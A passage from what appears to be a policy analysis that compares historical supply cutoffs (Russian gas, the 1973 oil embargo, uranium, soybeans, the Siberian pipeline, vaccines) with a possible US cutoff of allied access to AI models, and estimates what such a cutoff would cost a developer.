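The outcome was much closer to the lower forecast. German GDP grew by nearly 2 per cent in 2022, though it shrank by 0.4 per cent in the last quarter and then stagnated. From July 2022 to March 2023 Germany lost Russian gas equal to 41 per cent of its usual consumption. Extra imports, with Norway the largest source, equalled about a third of usual consumption. Gas use fell by 20 per cent overall, by 26 per cent in industry and by 17 per cent in households. Production in energy-intensive industries fell by close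 to 20 per cent, but output in the rest of industry barely declined.

Two of the three authors were assessing a forecast they had helped write. We also can't tell from growth figures what would have happened with Russian gas. But they argue that a 12 per cent loss could only be right if Germany would otherwise have grown by about 12 per cent, which is absurd. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, agreed that the predictions proved right but thought good policy was crucial, because the model assumes that prices still encourage people to save. Germany paid households according to their past consumption, so anyone who used less gas still saved the full market price of the gas they didn't use.

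GDP also leaves out some of the cost. Germany's spending on gas rose from about 1 per cent of national expenditure to around 4 per cent, and the government had to nationalise Uniper, its largest importer of Russian gas. A mild winter helped, but a drought and a shortfall in French nuclear power made the cutoff harder to manage.

Before the gas stopped, the German government kept buying it from Russia, and many people thought the government was slower to support Ukraine partly because it feared a cutoff in retaliation. Moll and colleagues calculate that Germany could have managed without Russian gas from April 2022 and still ended the winter with its storage a quarter full. If they are right, the threat influenced German policy for months because the government overestimated the damage a cutoff would do. An ally that has never tested how it would manage without American models could also overestimate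 the damage from losing them.

### The Arab oil embargo

In October 1973, during a war between Israel and Egypt and Syria, Arab oil producers agreed to cut production by 5 per cent a month until Israel left the territories it had occupied in 1967. Within weeks they had cut output by about a quarter. They also banned sales to the United States, which was sending arms to Israel, and then to the Netherlands and a few other countries. Britain and France were on a list of friendly countries that were supposed to get their normal deliveries.

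The ban on particular countries did not fully work because a refinery can usually replace one country's oil with another's. The big international oil companies controlled much of the shipping. They sent oil from Iran, Nigeria and Venezuela to the banned countries and Arab oil to the rest, so that all the countries were short by a similar proportion. The British prime minister, Edward Heath, pressed BP and Shell to deliver Britain's full supply, which its status as a friendly country had seemed to promise, but both refused.

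Buyers could not get around the production cut by rerouting oil, because there was less oil in total. The official price of Gulf oil rose from about $3 a barrel to nearly $12 by January 1974. A producer that sold a quarter less at four times the price earned three times as much, so the exporters had no commercial reason to restore production quickly.

Western Europe bought most of its oil from Arab producers and was a far more important customer than the United States, which got less than a tenth of its oil from them. Both paid the higher price. The producers lifted the ban on the United States in March 1974, after five months, and the ban on the Netherlands that summer, although Israel had agreed only to pull back its forces from part of Sinai and had not returned to the 1967 lines. The producers had more success with countries they had not banned. In November 1973 the European Community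 and then Japan issued statements closer to the Arab position.

American GDP contracted by 2.5 per cent after the oil shock, compared with 0.9 per cent in Germany, according to figures that Moll and colleagues cite. Tight monetary policy may explain part of this. Oil also mattered more than gas did in 2022, because spending on oil rose from about 1.5 to 7 per cent of world GDP, while spending on gas peaked at 3.5 per cent. In the simple model, a 20 per cent cut causes a loss of 2.7 per cent when *α* is 1 per cent and 4.5 per cent when *α* is 2 per cent.

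The 1973 oil embargo did eventually hurt the exporters, but it took more than ten years. Importers spent the following decade protecting themselves. In 1974 they founded the International Energy Agency, whose members must hold stocks equal to 90 days of net imports and share oil in an emergency. The United States created a strategic reserve, France built nuclear power stations, and companies developed oilfields in Alaska and the North Sea. By 1985 OPEC's share of world production had fallen from over half to about 30 per cent, and the oil price collapsed the next year.

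A ban on one ally's use of an AI model would probably be harder to evade than the oil ban was, because a developer can check every account that sends a request, while nobody could trace each barrel. A shortage of computing power would work more like the production cut, raising prices and waiting times for every buyer, including friendly ones.

### Qatar in 2026, a supplier that wanted to deliver

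Before the war between the United States and Iran began in February 2026, Qatar supplied about a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas (LNG), mostly under long-term contracts. In March, missiles badly damaged two of the 14 production units at its main export plant, and Iranian attacks on ships closed most of the route through the Strait of Hormuz. The state company QatarEnergy declared force majeure for the first time, according to gCaptain's *Qatar Loses First LNG Customer Since War Disrupted Flows* (2026).

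MarineLink's *Qatar Extends LNG Force Majeure to Edison, Some Asian Clients* (2026) reported that Qatar exported 18 LNG cargoes up to the end of August, compared with 509 in the same months of 2025. One of its largest European customers, the Italian utility Edison, had a contract for about 10 per cent of Italy's gas. By late September, Edison had lost 35 cargoes and replaced 23 of them, mainly from the United States. Customers in Bangladesh and Pakistan also received force majeure notices. Qatar wanted only money from these buyers, and its budget deficit grew as it lost the income. Flows had recovered to about a third of their pre-war level by October, but the notices still ran to the end of the year.

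Qatar renewed these notices month by month, which made planning difficult. Customers that signed long contracts elsewhere would have too much gas if Qatar's supply recovered, while those that waited had to buy single cargoes at the highest prices in years. Allied users faced a smaller version of this problem in June, when they had no reliable estimate of how long the suspension would last.

In November the Polish company Orlen became the first customer to cancel a contract. The war was one motive and price was another, since the contract was among the most expensive of its kind. But the same contract had allowed Poland to start importing LNG in 2015, which made it less dependent on Russia. Poland therefore lost gas from both a hostile supplier and a friendly one within five years. Orlen has signed other contracts for LNG from Texas and Louisiana. Even QatarEnergy has turned to American gas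 and is now the largest buyer, according to Gnana (2026), *QatarEnergy turns to US LNG with Woodside deal*.

Europe as a whole has moved the same way. The Council of the EU's *Where does the EU's gas come from?* shows imports from Russia, including LNG, falling from over 150 bcm in 2021 to 36 bcm in 2025, while imports from the United States rose from 18.9 to 75.6 bcm. EU law will ban the remaining Russian gas by the end of 2027. The think tank Strategic Perspectives, quoted in Agence Europe's *EU dependence on Russian gas is turning into a dependence on US*, warns of a possible new dependence on a single supplier. An ally in a serious dispute with Washington might now have to worry about both its gas supply and its access to AI models.

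### Where gas and AI models differ

Russia was not an ally of the countries it cut off in 2022, and it was fighting a war they opposed. Under Drezner's theory, they would count as adversaries. An American quarrel with an ally over trade or defence spending would be much milder, so the 2022 cutoffs are a poor guide to how likely a cutoff between allies is. They do show that being the largest customer is not enough to prevent one. The 1973 embargo is closer to a dispute between friendly countries, since Saudi Arabia had been an American security partner for decades and still banned oil sales to the United States.

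Russia also depended on gas pipelines, which should have made it more cautious about a cutoff than an AI supplier would be. Gazprom could not send its Siberian gas to anyone else, and four years after the cutoff it still had not replaced the sales. A developer can find other users for an ally's computing power much faster, so by Hirschman's argument the prospect of lost sales would restrain it less. But an ally can also replace an AI model faster than a gas supply, because it does not need to build an import terminal.

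Stored gas gave Germany time. The country entered the winter with its storage nearly full and finished with about 160 terawatt-hours, roughly 65 per cent of capacity. The closest equivalent for a hospital is an open-weight model on its own machines. Without one, the hospital would have almost no substitute on the first day of a cutoff, like the glass furnace, even if the national economy were barely affected.

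A list of cutoffs also leaves out suppliers that kept delivering. Norway, a NATO ally, increased its exports when Germany needed gas in 2022, and American LNG helped as well. Both sold at very high prices, so the suppliers had a commercial reason to deliver as well as a political one. Poorer customers did worse. Pakistan had long-term LNG contracts, but the European traders supplying it failed to deliver several cargoes in 2021 and 2022. Prices elsewhere were far higher, and the contracts capped the penalty for not delivering.

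The United States withdrew two AI models in June because officials feared what some users might do with them. Gas and oil are not good parallels, since Norway had no reason to fear what Germans would do with its gas. Uranium is a closer parallel, because suppliers worry that a buyer could make weapons from it.

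## How often has the United States or another ally cut off its friends?

Most nuclear reactors need uranium in which 2 to 4 per cent of the atoms can sustain a chain reaction. In natural uranium the share is about 0.7 per cent, so an enrichment plant has to raise it first. At the start of the 1970s the US government owned the only enrichment plants that supplied customers outside the communist countries, and most allies building reactors depended on them.

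### Uranium from the United States and Canada

In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the country's three uranium enrichment plants, told utilities to order their fuel about eight years ahead. They rushed to sign, because fuel costs little compared with a reactor, which is useless without it. By the summer of 1974 orders had reached the plants' limit, and the commission stopped taking new ones. It honoured existing contracts, but new orders did not resume for about five years.

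Being a good customer did not guarantee a country one of the last contracts for US uranium enrichment. In June 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission signed provisional contracts to supply enriched uranium for reactors in Egypt, Israel and Iran because the president had promised them, according to *Allocation of Uranium Enrichment Services to Fuel Foreign and Domestic Nuclear Reactors*, a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

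Congress then tightened the conditions for nuclear exports in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, and some European utilities stopped trusting that export licences would arrive on time. A letter from the Department of Energy (1979), which had taken over the plants, reports that a West German utility had ended its contract for one reactor that February because it felt that American supply was not assured, though it had no complaint about quality or schedules. Another German contract ended in April, and the department expected to lose two more. Staff at the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, wrote that Europeans saw American policy as "erratic, disruptive and restrictive".

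Urenco, an enrichment company owned by West Germany, Britain and the Netherlands, was to supply the fuel for the first German reactor. By 1983 the American share of the world market had fallen to 60 per cent, according to *Uranium Enrichment* (Mahrenholz and Quasebarth, 1983), a report for the Congressional Budget Office.

The closed order book was only one cause. The three governments had agreed to set up Urenco in 1970, and a French paper, *International contracts on uranium enrichment* (1973), already argued that users needed an alternative to a sole supplier that set both the price and the conditions. American enrichment had also become expensive, at $140 a unit in 1983 against $100 to $120 abroad, partly because the old plants used so much electricity. In *The Federal Uranium Enrichment Program and the Criteria and Full Cost Recovery* (1986), Montange writes that foreign competition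 was perhaps inevitable but that American policy hastened it. He had advised clients in the uranium industry, which had its own disputes with the department.

Canada's uranium cutoff looks more like the June 2026 suspension, because fear of misuse caused both. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. Canada then demanded stricter safeguards from all its uranium customers, and on 1 January 1977 it stopped shipments to the European Community, Japan and Switzerland, which had not yet accepted them. None of these buyers had caused the alarm. Deliveries to the Community resumed about a year later, after the two sides agreed on terms. The cutoff did Canada little lasting harm, and in the 1980s the country became the world's largest uranium exporter.

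### The soybean embargo of 1973

On 13 June 1973, President Richard Nixon announced a freeze on most American prices and said he would ask Congress for power to control food exports. "We will keep the export commitments we have made as a nation," he added, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Two weeks later his administration banned exports of soybeans and cottonseed.

The shortage began when the anchovy catch failed off Peru. Farmers around the world fed their animals on fishmeal, and when it ran short they turned to soybeans. Soybean prices jumped while Nixon was trying to control inflation and fend off the Watergate investigations. The legal basis for export controls was doubtful. On 12 June one of Nixon's economic advisers had reported that neither the Commerce Department nor the Agriculture Department thought existing export law allowed immediate controls, but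 the government then used that law anyway.

The full embargo lasted five days. From 2 July the Commerce Department licensed exports again, but only for half of the undelivered amount on each soybean contract. It lifted all controls on 1 October, when the harvest turned out to be ample.

In 1973 Washington cancelled soybean contracts without consulting Japan, the largest foreign buyer of American farm products. Japan imported 97 per cent of its soybeans, about 90 per cent of them from the United States. *U.S. Embargoes on Agricultural Exports* (Lipovsky, Grant and colleagues, 1983), a study for the US trade commission, shows that Japan received slightly more American soybeans in 1973 than in 1972, and 9 per cent fewer in 1974. But the price per ton rose by 78 per cent in 1973, which made Japanese beef more expensive.

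Japan began to treat food security as a policy of its own. In 1974 it created a development agency that later invested in the Cerrado, a Brazilian savannah whose soil most people thought too poor for large farms. The Japanese and Brazilian governments shared the cost of the programme, which ran for about 20 years and came to billions of dollars. Over 60 per cent of Brazil's soybeans now grow there, according to *Trade Conflicts and Long-Term Consequences* (Colussi, Coppess and colleagues, 2025). Brazil overtook the United States as a soybean exporter in 2013, and in 2024 it exported 3.8 billion bushels, compared with 1.8 billion from the United States.

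The embargo alone does not explain Brazil's rise as a competitor, although people often tell the story that way. Brazil was already promoting soybeans in the 1960s to save foreign currency, according to the USDA Economic Research Service, and Colussi and colleagues say the Japanese programme had little effect on production in the 1970s. Japan kept buying American soybeans, and the American share of its soybean imports rose from 88 per cent in 1973 to 97 per cent in 1982. Over roughly the same years, the American share of world soybean exports fell from 80 to 61 per cent, so the United States lost market share outside Japan.

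### The Siberian pipeline, 1981–82

In December 1981 Poland's communist government imposed martial law. President Ronald Reagan blamed Moscow and banned American sales of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, which was building a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. European companies were supplying the compressors, which contained rotors made or designed by General Electric. On 18 June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American firms and to foreign companies that used American designs under licence.

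The Reagan administration mainly feared that buying Soviet gas would leave NATO allies exposed to a cutoff, a concern that looked much better founded in 2022. European governments wanted less dependence on Middle Eastern oil and more work for their factories. Hardt and Gold (1982) estimated in *Soviet Gas Pipeline*, a briefing for Congress, that equipment orders for this and other Soviet pipelines could total $10 billion to $15 billion.

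Allied governments told their companies to disobey the embargo. Britain's trade secretary forbade four firms to comply with it, as Hansard (1982) records. In France, the Texas company Dresser had told its subsidiary to stop work, so the French government used a 1959 law to requisition the subsidiary's services. Three finished compressors left Le Havre by ship in August.

The Commerce Department then barred Dresser France and another French company, Creusot-Loire, from receiving any American goods, services or technology. An American judge refused to block the penalties, partly because the firms had not shown that the sanctions would irreparably harm them. But within about a week the Treasury secretary conceded that the penalties were too broad and limited them to oil and gas equipment, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. softens ban*. British, Italian and German firms that shipped equipment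 received the milder penalties.

Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November. In return, he said in an address published by the Reagan Library (1982), the allies had agreed not to sign new Soviet gas contracts during a joint study of alternatives, and to tighten controls on strategic exports. He denied a reporter's suggestion that the Europeans had given up "pretty much nothing". But the reporter was closer to the truth on what mattered most to the Europeans, since they kept their contracts and the Soviet Union finished the pipeline.

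American manufacturers lost business because of the pipeline dispute, though it is hard to say how much. Their share of Soviet imports of oil and gas equipment fell from about 25 per cent in the mid-1970s to under 1 per cent in 1983, according to industry letters in the Reagan Library's *International Trade XV*. The letters come from lobbyists, and much of the fall may have come before the dispute, because the controls they complain about date from 1978. In the same file, Senator Lloyd Bentsen of Texas wrote that the controls encouraged foreign companies to "engineer out" American parts in favour of more assured sources, a point that applies to allied buyers too.

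France could requisition the compressors because they were in a French factory, but it cannot requisition a model whose weights are stored in Virginia.

### Vaccines in 2021

In early 2021 Canada got its Pfizer vaccine from Belgium, although Pfizer had a large plant in Michigan a few hours' drive from the border. The US government had bought the early output of American plants in advance and used the Defense Production Act to put its own orders first. This had much the same effect as an export ban, though Washington had not formally imposed one. In March it agreed to lend Canada and Mexico four million doses of the AstraZeneca vaccine, which American regulators had not approved.

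The EU's factories were exporting millions of vaccine doses while AstraZeneca was delivering far fewer to Europeans than they expected. From 30 January, companies needed permission to export vaccines from the EU. Norway and Switzerland were exempt until the Commission tightened the rules in March.

With the Commission's approval, Italy used the new power that month to stop 250,000 doses bound for Australia, arguing that Australia had few infections. This was the only refusal among some 380 requests by late March, so the system worked more as a threat than a ban. The system ended in December.

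Canada and Australia later arranged for Moderna to build vaccine plants in their countries, but the plants opened only after the emergency had passed.

### Three cases from 2025

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips. It is the only case in this section in which a supplier listed which friends it trusted. The administration wanted to keep chips from reaching China through other countries and to keep the largest AI systems in the United States and a few close partners. The top tier of eighteen included twelve NATO members, along with Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and neutral Ireland. The other nineteen NATO allies were in the middle tier, including Poland, which spent a larger share of its national income on defence than any other member. The middle tier included 17 of the 27 EU countries, although goods move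 freely inside the EU.

Under the basic cap, a middle-tier country could import about 50,000 advanced chips over two years, and more if it signed an agreement with Washington or its companies met strict security conditions. The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May, two days before its main obligations were due to take effect. The Commerce Department said the rule would have "stifled American innovation", as Just Security noted, and complained that it relegated dozens of countries to second-class status. Nvidia, the main seller of the chips, had campaigned against the rule, and Poland and others had protested, but it is unclear how much either influenced the decision.

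In 2025 Ukraine lost access to American intelligence and satellite images it was already using. On 28 February President Donald Trump and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, quarrelled in front of cameras at the White House. Within a week Washington had paused arms deliveries and stopped sharing intelligence. Keith Kellogg, Trump's envoy, compared the pause to hitting a mule on the nose to get its attention. Maxar, an American satellite company, also disabled Ukrainian users' accounts in a US government programme that gave them its images, although the satellites and software still worked.

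On 11 March Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and Washington lifted the pause the same day. By then Russian forces had retaken much of the land that Ukraine held in Russia's Kursk region. Their advance had begun before the pause, so it is hard to know how much the missing intelligence contributed. Ukraine has since turned more to European sources. Macron claimed in January 2026 that France now supplied two-thirds of Ukraine's intelligence, but outsiders cannot check this.

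The International Criminal Court is not a state, but most American allies belong to it, and Japan and Germany pay the largest shares of its budget. The United States sanctioned the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025 after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. In May, the Associated Press reported that he had lost his Microsoft mailbox and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

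Microsoft said that it had never stopped serving the court. That can be true even if one man lost his mailbox, but it omits the warning that the company reportedly gave the court. Microsoft also said that it had since changed its policies, and that four judges whom Washington sanctioned in June 2025 had kept their accounts. The sanctions law had not changed, so the company's own rules evidently made some difference. The court nevertheless confirmed in October that it planned to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package.

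### The cases compared

| Case | Trigger | Duration | Buyer's weight | Exemption for allies | Later effect on the supplier's market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US soybeans, 1973 | Shortage and food prices | Five days of embargo, then three months of rationing | Japan took 28 per cent of US soybean exports that year | None | Share of world exports fell from 80 to 61 per cent in nine years, but share of Japan's imports rose |
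| US uranium enrichment, 1974 | Full order book | About five years for new orders | Allied utilities were major customers | None | From near monopoly to 60 per cent by 1983, for several reasons |
| Canadian uranium, 1977 | Fear of weapons use | About a year for the European Community | Europe and Japan were among its main markets | None for allies that had not accepted the new terms | Little lasting loss |
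| Pipeline equipment, 1982 | Martial law in Poland | Five months for allied firms | Firms from four of the largest allied economies | Allied firms were the target | Under 1 per cent of Soviet equipment imports by 1983, partly because of older controls |
| Vaccines, 2021 | Shortage | Several months in the US, eleven in the EU | Canada and Australia were modest buyers | Some neighbours of the EU, at first | New plants in Canada and Australia |
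| AI chip caps, 2025 | Fear of diversion to China | Four months, never fully in force | Most of the capped allies were small buyers | Eighteen close partners | No clear effect |
| Intelligence for Ukraine, 2025 | Quarrel over peace talks | About a week | Negligible | Does not apply | More use of European sources |
| Court prosecutor's email, 2025 | US sanctions | No reported return of the account | One public body | None | The court chose a German replacement |

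The supplier's reason for a cutoff explains how long it lasted better than the buyer's importance does. Cutoffs caused by a quarrel ended when one side gave way, which took eleven days after the shouting match for Ukraine and five months for the Europeans. Those caused by a shortage lasted until supply increased, which took one harvest for soybeans, most of a year for vaccines and five years for new uranium customers. If a shortage of computing power ever leads the United States to ration foreign users, the wait would depend on how fast companies can build data centres and find electricity for them, so an ally should expect a wait closer to that for uranium than for soybeans.

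Japan's size did not protect it in 1973 or even get it advance notice. The best evidence that an ally's size helps is the pipeline dispute, in which four large European governments got the penalties softened within days. But they succeeded because they acted together and could keep shipping compressors without American permission. Their purchases from the United States had not stopped Reagan from imposing the ban. Ukraine, which was a negligible market and had no substitute for most of what it lost, accepted the American proposal at the next meeting.

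The eight cases fit Drezner's view that suppliers seldom threaten friends but usually get their way when they do. In most of them the supplier wanted no concession, and where it pressured a friend that had no alternative, the friend gave in. The cases fit the commercial peace, the theory that trade discourages conflict, poorly, since trade with Japan was large and still growing. They also give little support to Copeland's idea that suppliers act once they expect to lose the trade anyway, because hardly any of these buyers were preparing to leave.

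Buyers usually looked for alternatives but rarely had them when they needed them. Urenco, the European uranium enrichment company, is the best example of one that worked, and its owners started it before they needed it. The vaccine plants were not ready in time for the pandemic. Brazil's soybeans came decades too late for Japan, and about three-quarters of Brazil's soybean exports now go to China.

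After the United States embargoed grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1980, American farmers and grain companies complained that foreign buyers no longer trusted them. Their complaints led to a lasting protection for those buyers. A law that took effect in January 1983 barred the president from blocking farm exports already under contract for delivery within 270 days, except in a war or a national emergency. Buyers of AI services have no similar protection, and even if they did, a serious crisis might fall under the exceptions.

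### The quarrels that interrupted nothing

People remember embargoes more readily than years of normal trade. In 1985 New Zealand refused to let an American warship visit because Washington would not say whether the ship carried nuclear weapons. The United States stopped joint exercises, shared less intelligence and later suspended its promise to defend New Zealand. It did not restrict trade, and New Zealand kept buying American aircraft, computers and medicines.

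In March 2025, while Trump was imposing tariffs on Canada, Ontario put a 25 per cent surcharge on the electricity it sold to three American states. It withdrew the surcharge a day later, after Trump threatened higher tariffs. The electricity kept flowing throughout, as did Canadian oil, which made up more than half of American crude imports. During the Greenland crisis of January 2026, there were no reports of an American cloud, payment or AI provider cutting off Danish customers.

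These are large relationships in which both sides had a lot to lose, and they are the best support for the view that trade restrains suppliers. The supplier was angry, but unlike the suppliers in most of the cases in the table, it was not short of the goods or afraid of what the buyer would do with them.

The table also leaves out many restrictions. Congress banned arms deliveries to Turkey, a NATO ally, from 1975 to 1978 after its invasion of Cyprus. In the mid-1960s Washington refused to license the most powerful American computers for France's nuclear weapons programme, a restriction on an ally's computing power that few people mention now. France responded with a national plan to build its own computer industry, which never caught up with IBM.

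Informal restrictions are even easier to miss. In 1974 Japan's prime minister, Kakuei Tanaka, told President Gerald Ford that Japan relied on the United States for up to 90 per cent of some crops, and welcomed Ford's statement that he saw no need for export controls, according to a record in the Ford Library. That October the Agriculture Department asked exporters to clear sales of wheat, corn and soybeans with it before signing. The arrangement was voluntary and lasted five months. A list of embargoes would omit it and Anthropic's removal of SK Telecom at the White House's request, because both were informal.

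To estimate a fair base rate, a researcher would list every case in which an ally got most of some important good or service from one friendly state, whether or not supply was later interrupted, and then count the years with and without an interruption. The rate can depend heavily on which years are counted. From 1971 to 1982 the United States supplied about nine-tenths or more of Japan's soybeans and embargoed them once, a rate of one year in 12, or 8 per cent. Extending the count to 2025 adds no embargoes, so the rate falls to one year in 55, or less than 2 per cent.

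Even that figure is imprecise. If embargoes occur at random with the same probability each year, one in 55 years is consistent with any annual rate from well under 0.1 per cent to about 10 per cent. Pooling many goods and allies would narrow the range, but only if the researcher also graded severity. Otherwise five days without soybeans would count the same as five years without a new uranium contract.

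An ally preparing for a crisis also needs to know how likely it is to lose supply once a crisis has begun. Estimating that requires a list of past crises, including those in which supply continued, sorted by whether the supplier was angry, afraid or short of the goods. Nobody seems to have compiled one. A rough guess from the cases here is that a quarrel alone seldom stops supply between allies, and that fear or shortage stops it more often and with less regard for who the customer is.

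Three of the eight cases date from 2025, and 2026 has added several more. Recent events are easier to remember and find, which must explain some of the cluster, but probably not all of it, because the tools for cutting off access have changed. Nixon's officials needed a new licensing system to ration soybeans, whereas Maxar could shut out its Ukrainian users by changing who could log in.

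## How much would a supplier lose by cutting off allied customers?

Blocking an ally's accounts costs a developer almost nothing to carry out, so any financial restraint on a supplier state must come from the revenue its companies would lose. That loss depends on how much allies spend, whether the companies can sell the same computing power to other customers, and how many allied customers return once access is restored.

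### What American companies earn abroad

The most direct figure comes from Anthropic's stock market listing documents, which show that about a third of its 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, puts total revenue that year at $4.6 billion, so foreign customers paid about $1.5 billion. Sacra estimates that by the end of October 2026 Anthropic was selling at a rate of $80 billion a year. If a third still came from abroad, that would be about $27 billion a year.

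Foreign customers account for a much larger share of Anthropic's users than of its revenue. In September 2025 the company said that nearly 80 per cent of consumer use of its Claude models came from outside the United States (Malay Mail, 2025). But subscriptions brought in less than a fifth of that year's revenue, and most of the rest came from businesses that pay for what they use. An allied government that judged its importance to the company by its citizens' accounts would overestimate it.

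The big cloud companies earn much of their revenue outside the United States. Microsoft earned about 49 per cent of its revenue there in the year to June 2025, according to its annual report. In 2024 the figure was about 51 per cent for Alphabet, Google's parent, and 31 per cent for Amazon. These shares cover everything the companies sell, including Windows licences, advertising and retail goods, and none of the three reports a separate share for AI. OpenAI does not seem to have published a breakdown of its revenue by region.

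Company accounts sort sales by country or region, so outsiders can't calculate the allied share exactly. Amazon's accounts allow the closest estimate because they list Germany, Britain and Japan separately. Those three allies made up about 17 per cent of its 2024 sales, more than half of its foreign sales. Anthropic does not offer its models in China or Russia, so allies probably account for most of the third of its sales made abroad. Some of that third must come from other countries, such as India and Brazil.

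### A simple model

The figures in this example are illustrative. A developer earns *R* = $100 billion a year, somewhat more than Anthropic's rate in October. Allies provide a share *a* = 30 per cent of that, which is probably on the high side. A cutoff lasts *T* = 60 days, and by selling the freed computing power to others the developer recovers a fraction *s* of the lost allied revenue. The short-run loss is

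$$L = aR\cdot\frac{T}{365}\cdot(1-s)$$

If the developer resells nothing, it loses 0.3 × 100 × 60/365, or about $4.9 billion. If it resells 80 per cent of the capacity at the old price, it loses about $1 billion.

The formula counts lost revenue rather than lost profit because the developer's costs would hardly fall if it cut off European customers. It would still have to pay for the computing power it had committed to buy. In September, *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026) reported that Anthropic had committed to $518 billion of computing power that it largely could not cancel. By early November its commitments had reached $895.4 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

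Different assumptions change the result a lot:

| What happens during the 60 days | Developer's loss |
|---|---|
| It resells nothing | $4.9 billion |
| It resells 80 per cent of the capacity at the old price | $1.0 billion |
| It resells 80 per cent at half the old price | $3.0 billion |
| It resells 80 per cent, but prices fall by 10 per cent for every customer | $2.5 billion |
| Allies lose only the strongest model and switch to a cheaper one | $1.5 billion |
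| It resells 90 per cent at a price 20 per cent higher | A gain of $0.4 billion |
| The order also stops service to everyone else | $16.4 billion |

Half price is a realistic possibility because some of the capacity would become free during European mornings, when most Americans are asleep. A developer could fill those hours with more batch processing, which is work that does not need an immediate answer and which Anthropic already sells at a discount.

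Prices might fall for everyone if all the allies lost access together, since the developer would be trying to resell 30 per cent of its capacity at once. Cutting off a single small ally would not have this effect. If that ally provided 1 per cent of revenue, a 60-day cutoff would cost the developer about $160 million if it resold none of the freed capacity and $33 million if it resold 80 per cent.

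The row for the strongest model assumes that this model brings in half of allied sales. At the prices Sacra lists, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 costs 40 per cent as much as its Fable 5.1 for the same amount of text. Customers who moved down to it would therefore still pay something, and $1.5 billion is the loss before any resale. Tiered access costs the supplier much less than a full cutoff, which is one reason to expect more of it.

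The last row resembles the June 2026 suspension, though that covered only two models. On these figures, cutting off everyone costs the supplier more than three times as much as cutting off only allies if nothing is resold, and almost 17 times as much if 80 per cent is resold. A developer able to check nationality would avoid that extra cost.

### Customers who never return

If the developer permanently lost a tenth of its allied sales, that would cost it another $3 billion a year. The accumulated loss would match a short-run loss of $1 billion after four months, and one of $4.9 billion after about 20 months.

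The $3 billion is also revenue, not profit, and over several years a developer could offset some of the loss by finding other buyers or renting fewer chips. At the 15 per cent adjusted operating margin that Anthropic reported for the third quarter of 2026, $3 billion of sales would yield about $450 million of profit. The company's market value would probably fall by more than that, because investors pay for future growth. Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May was about 12 times its annual rate of sales in October. At that multiple, losing $3 billion of yearly sales would take about $36 billion off a company's value, far more than any loss in the table.

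The tenth is a guess. Contracts would not keep many customers from leaving. By the end of September, Anthropic's customers had committed to only $13.8 billion of future purchases, about two months of sales. Companies often use OpenAI and Anthropic side by side and move work between them as new models come out. Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic started selling a competing legal product. Because switching is so easy, customers who left could also easily return.

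Customers who install an open-weight model on their own machines are less likely to return, because they have paid for the hardware and rebuilt their software around the model. After a government-ordered cutoff, they would also have good reason to avoid other American developers. ORF Middle East describes DeepSeek's V4 models, which the Chinese company released with open weights on 24 April 2026, as a counter-offer to countries that could not get Anthropic's Mythos.

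Today's sales understate what a departing customer is worth. Sacra reports net revenue retention of about 900 per cent at Anthropic, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. Growth that fast can't last long, but a developer that lost a tenth of its allied customers now would also lose any further growth in their spending.

### Could the developer really resell the capacity?

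A supplier that cuts off allied customers can switch its chips to other users within seconds, whereas Gazprom could not redirect its Siberian gas. A chip in Virginia that was serving a hospital in Lyon can serve a law firm in Ohio instead. How much of this capacity the supplier can resell depends on how many other users are waiting, but a developer can use whatever is left to train its next model.

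Leicht's May 2026 essay *Cut Off* argues that suppliers will have plenty of other buyers. Developers therefore have much less reason to court a large market than software companies did. Leicht warns buyers that "you cannot count on your role as 'interested buyer'" to secure access. He also expects politics to increase the competition among buyers. A proposal in the US Congress would have given Americans the right of first refusal on American chips, and Leicht thinks a similar rule might one day cover models' answers.

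Anthropic's spending supports his view. The company agreed to pay SpaceX, whose xAI unit develops rival models, $1.25 billion a month through 2029 for computing capacity, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term capacity at higher prices than usual. This was the main reason its operating margin fell, taking it from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million.

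Falling prices are the best evidence against Leicht's argument. Anthropic estimated that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, and OpenAI has also been cutting prices aggressively. Prices usually fall when sellers have more than they can sell. Leicht replies that greater efficiency lowers the price of last year's abilities but not of the newest ones. In November Fable 5.1 cost five times as much as Anthropic's smaller Sonnet 5.5, so customers who need the strongest model still pay much more.

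Anthropic cut its prices in the same quarter that it rented extra capacity at a premium, which a company with idle chips would not do. The cuts more likely reflect competition and cheaper production than surplus computing power. Late in 2026, a developer could probably resell 80 per cent of the capacity freed by losing a single ally. Whether it could do so after losing all its allied customers at once is much less certain.

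The shortage may not last. Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure at an annual rate of about $39 billion in the third quarter, and it owes $69.8 billion for computing power in the 12 months after September. If its suppliers deliver on time and demand grows more slowly than its computing capacity, it could struggle to use all its chips. Allied customers would then be hard to replace, and *s* would fall towards zero.

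In a shortage, however, commercial interest can work against allies. If American buyers offered 20 per cent more for the same capacity, a developer would earn more by throttling its allied customers than by serving them. Leicht doubts that allied governments or European firms would outbid American buyers, because few of these governments are used to paying millions of dollars for AI subscriptions and the firms earn relatively little from software.

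### Who pays and who decides

The developer's shareholders would bear most of the loss, and its business partners would bear some of it. About 47 per cent of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through distributors such as Amazon and Google. Anthropic counts the distributors' cut as its own revenue (Patience, 2026, *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*), so some of the $4.9 billion in the example would have gone to them. Companies that rent computing power to the developer would lose less, because the developer would still have to pay them.

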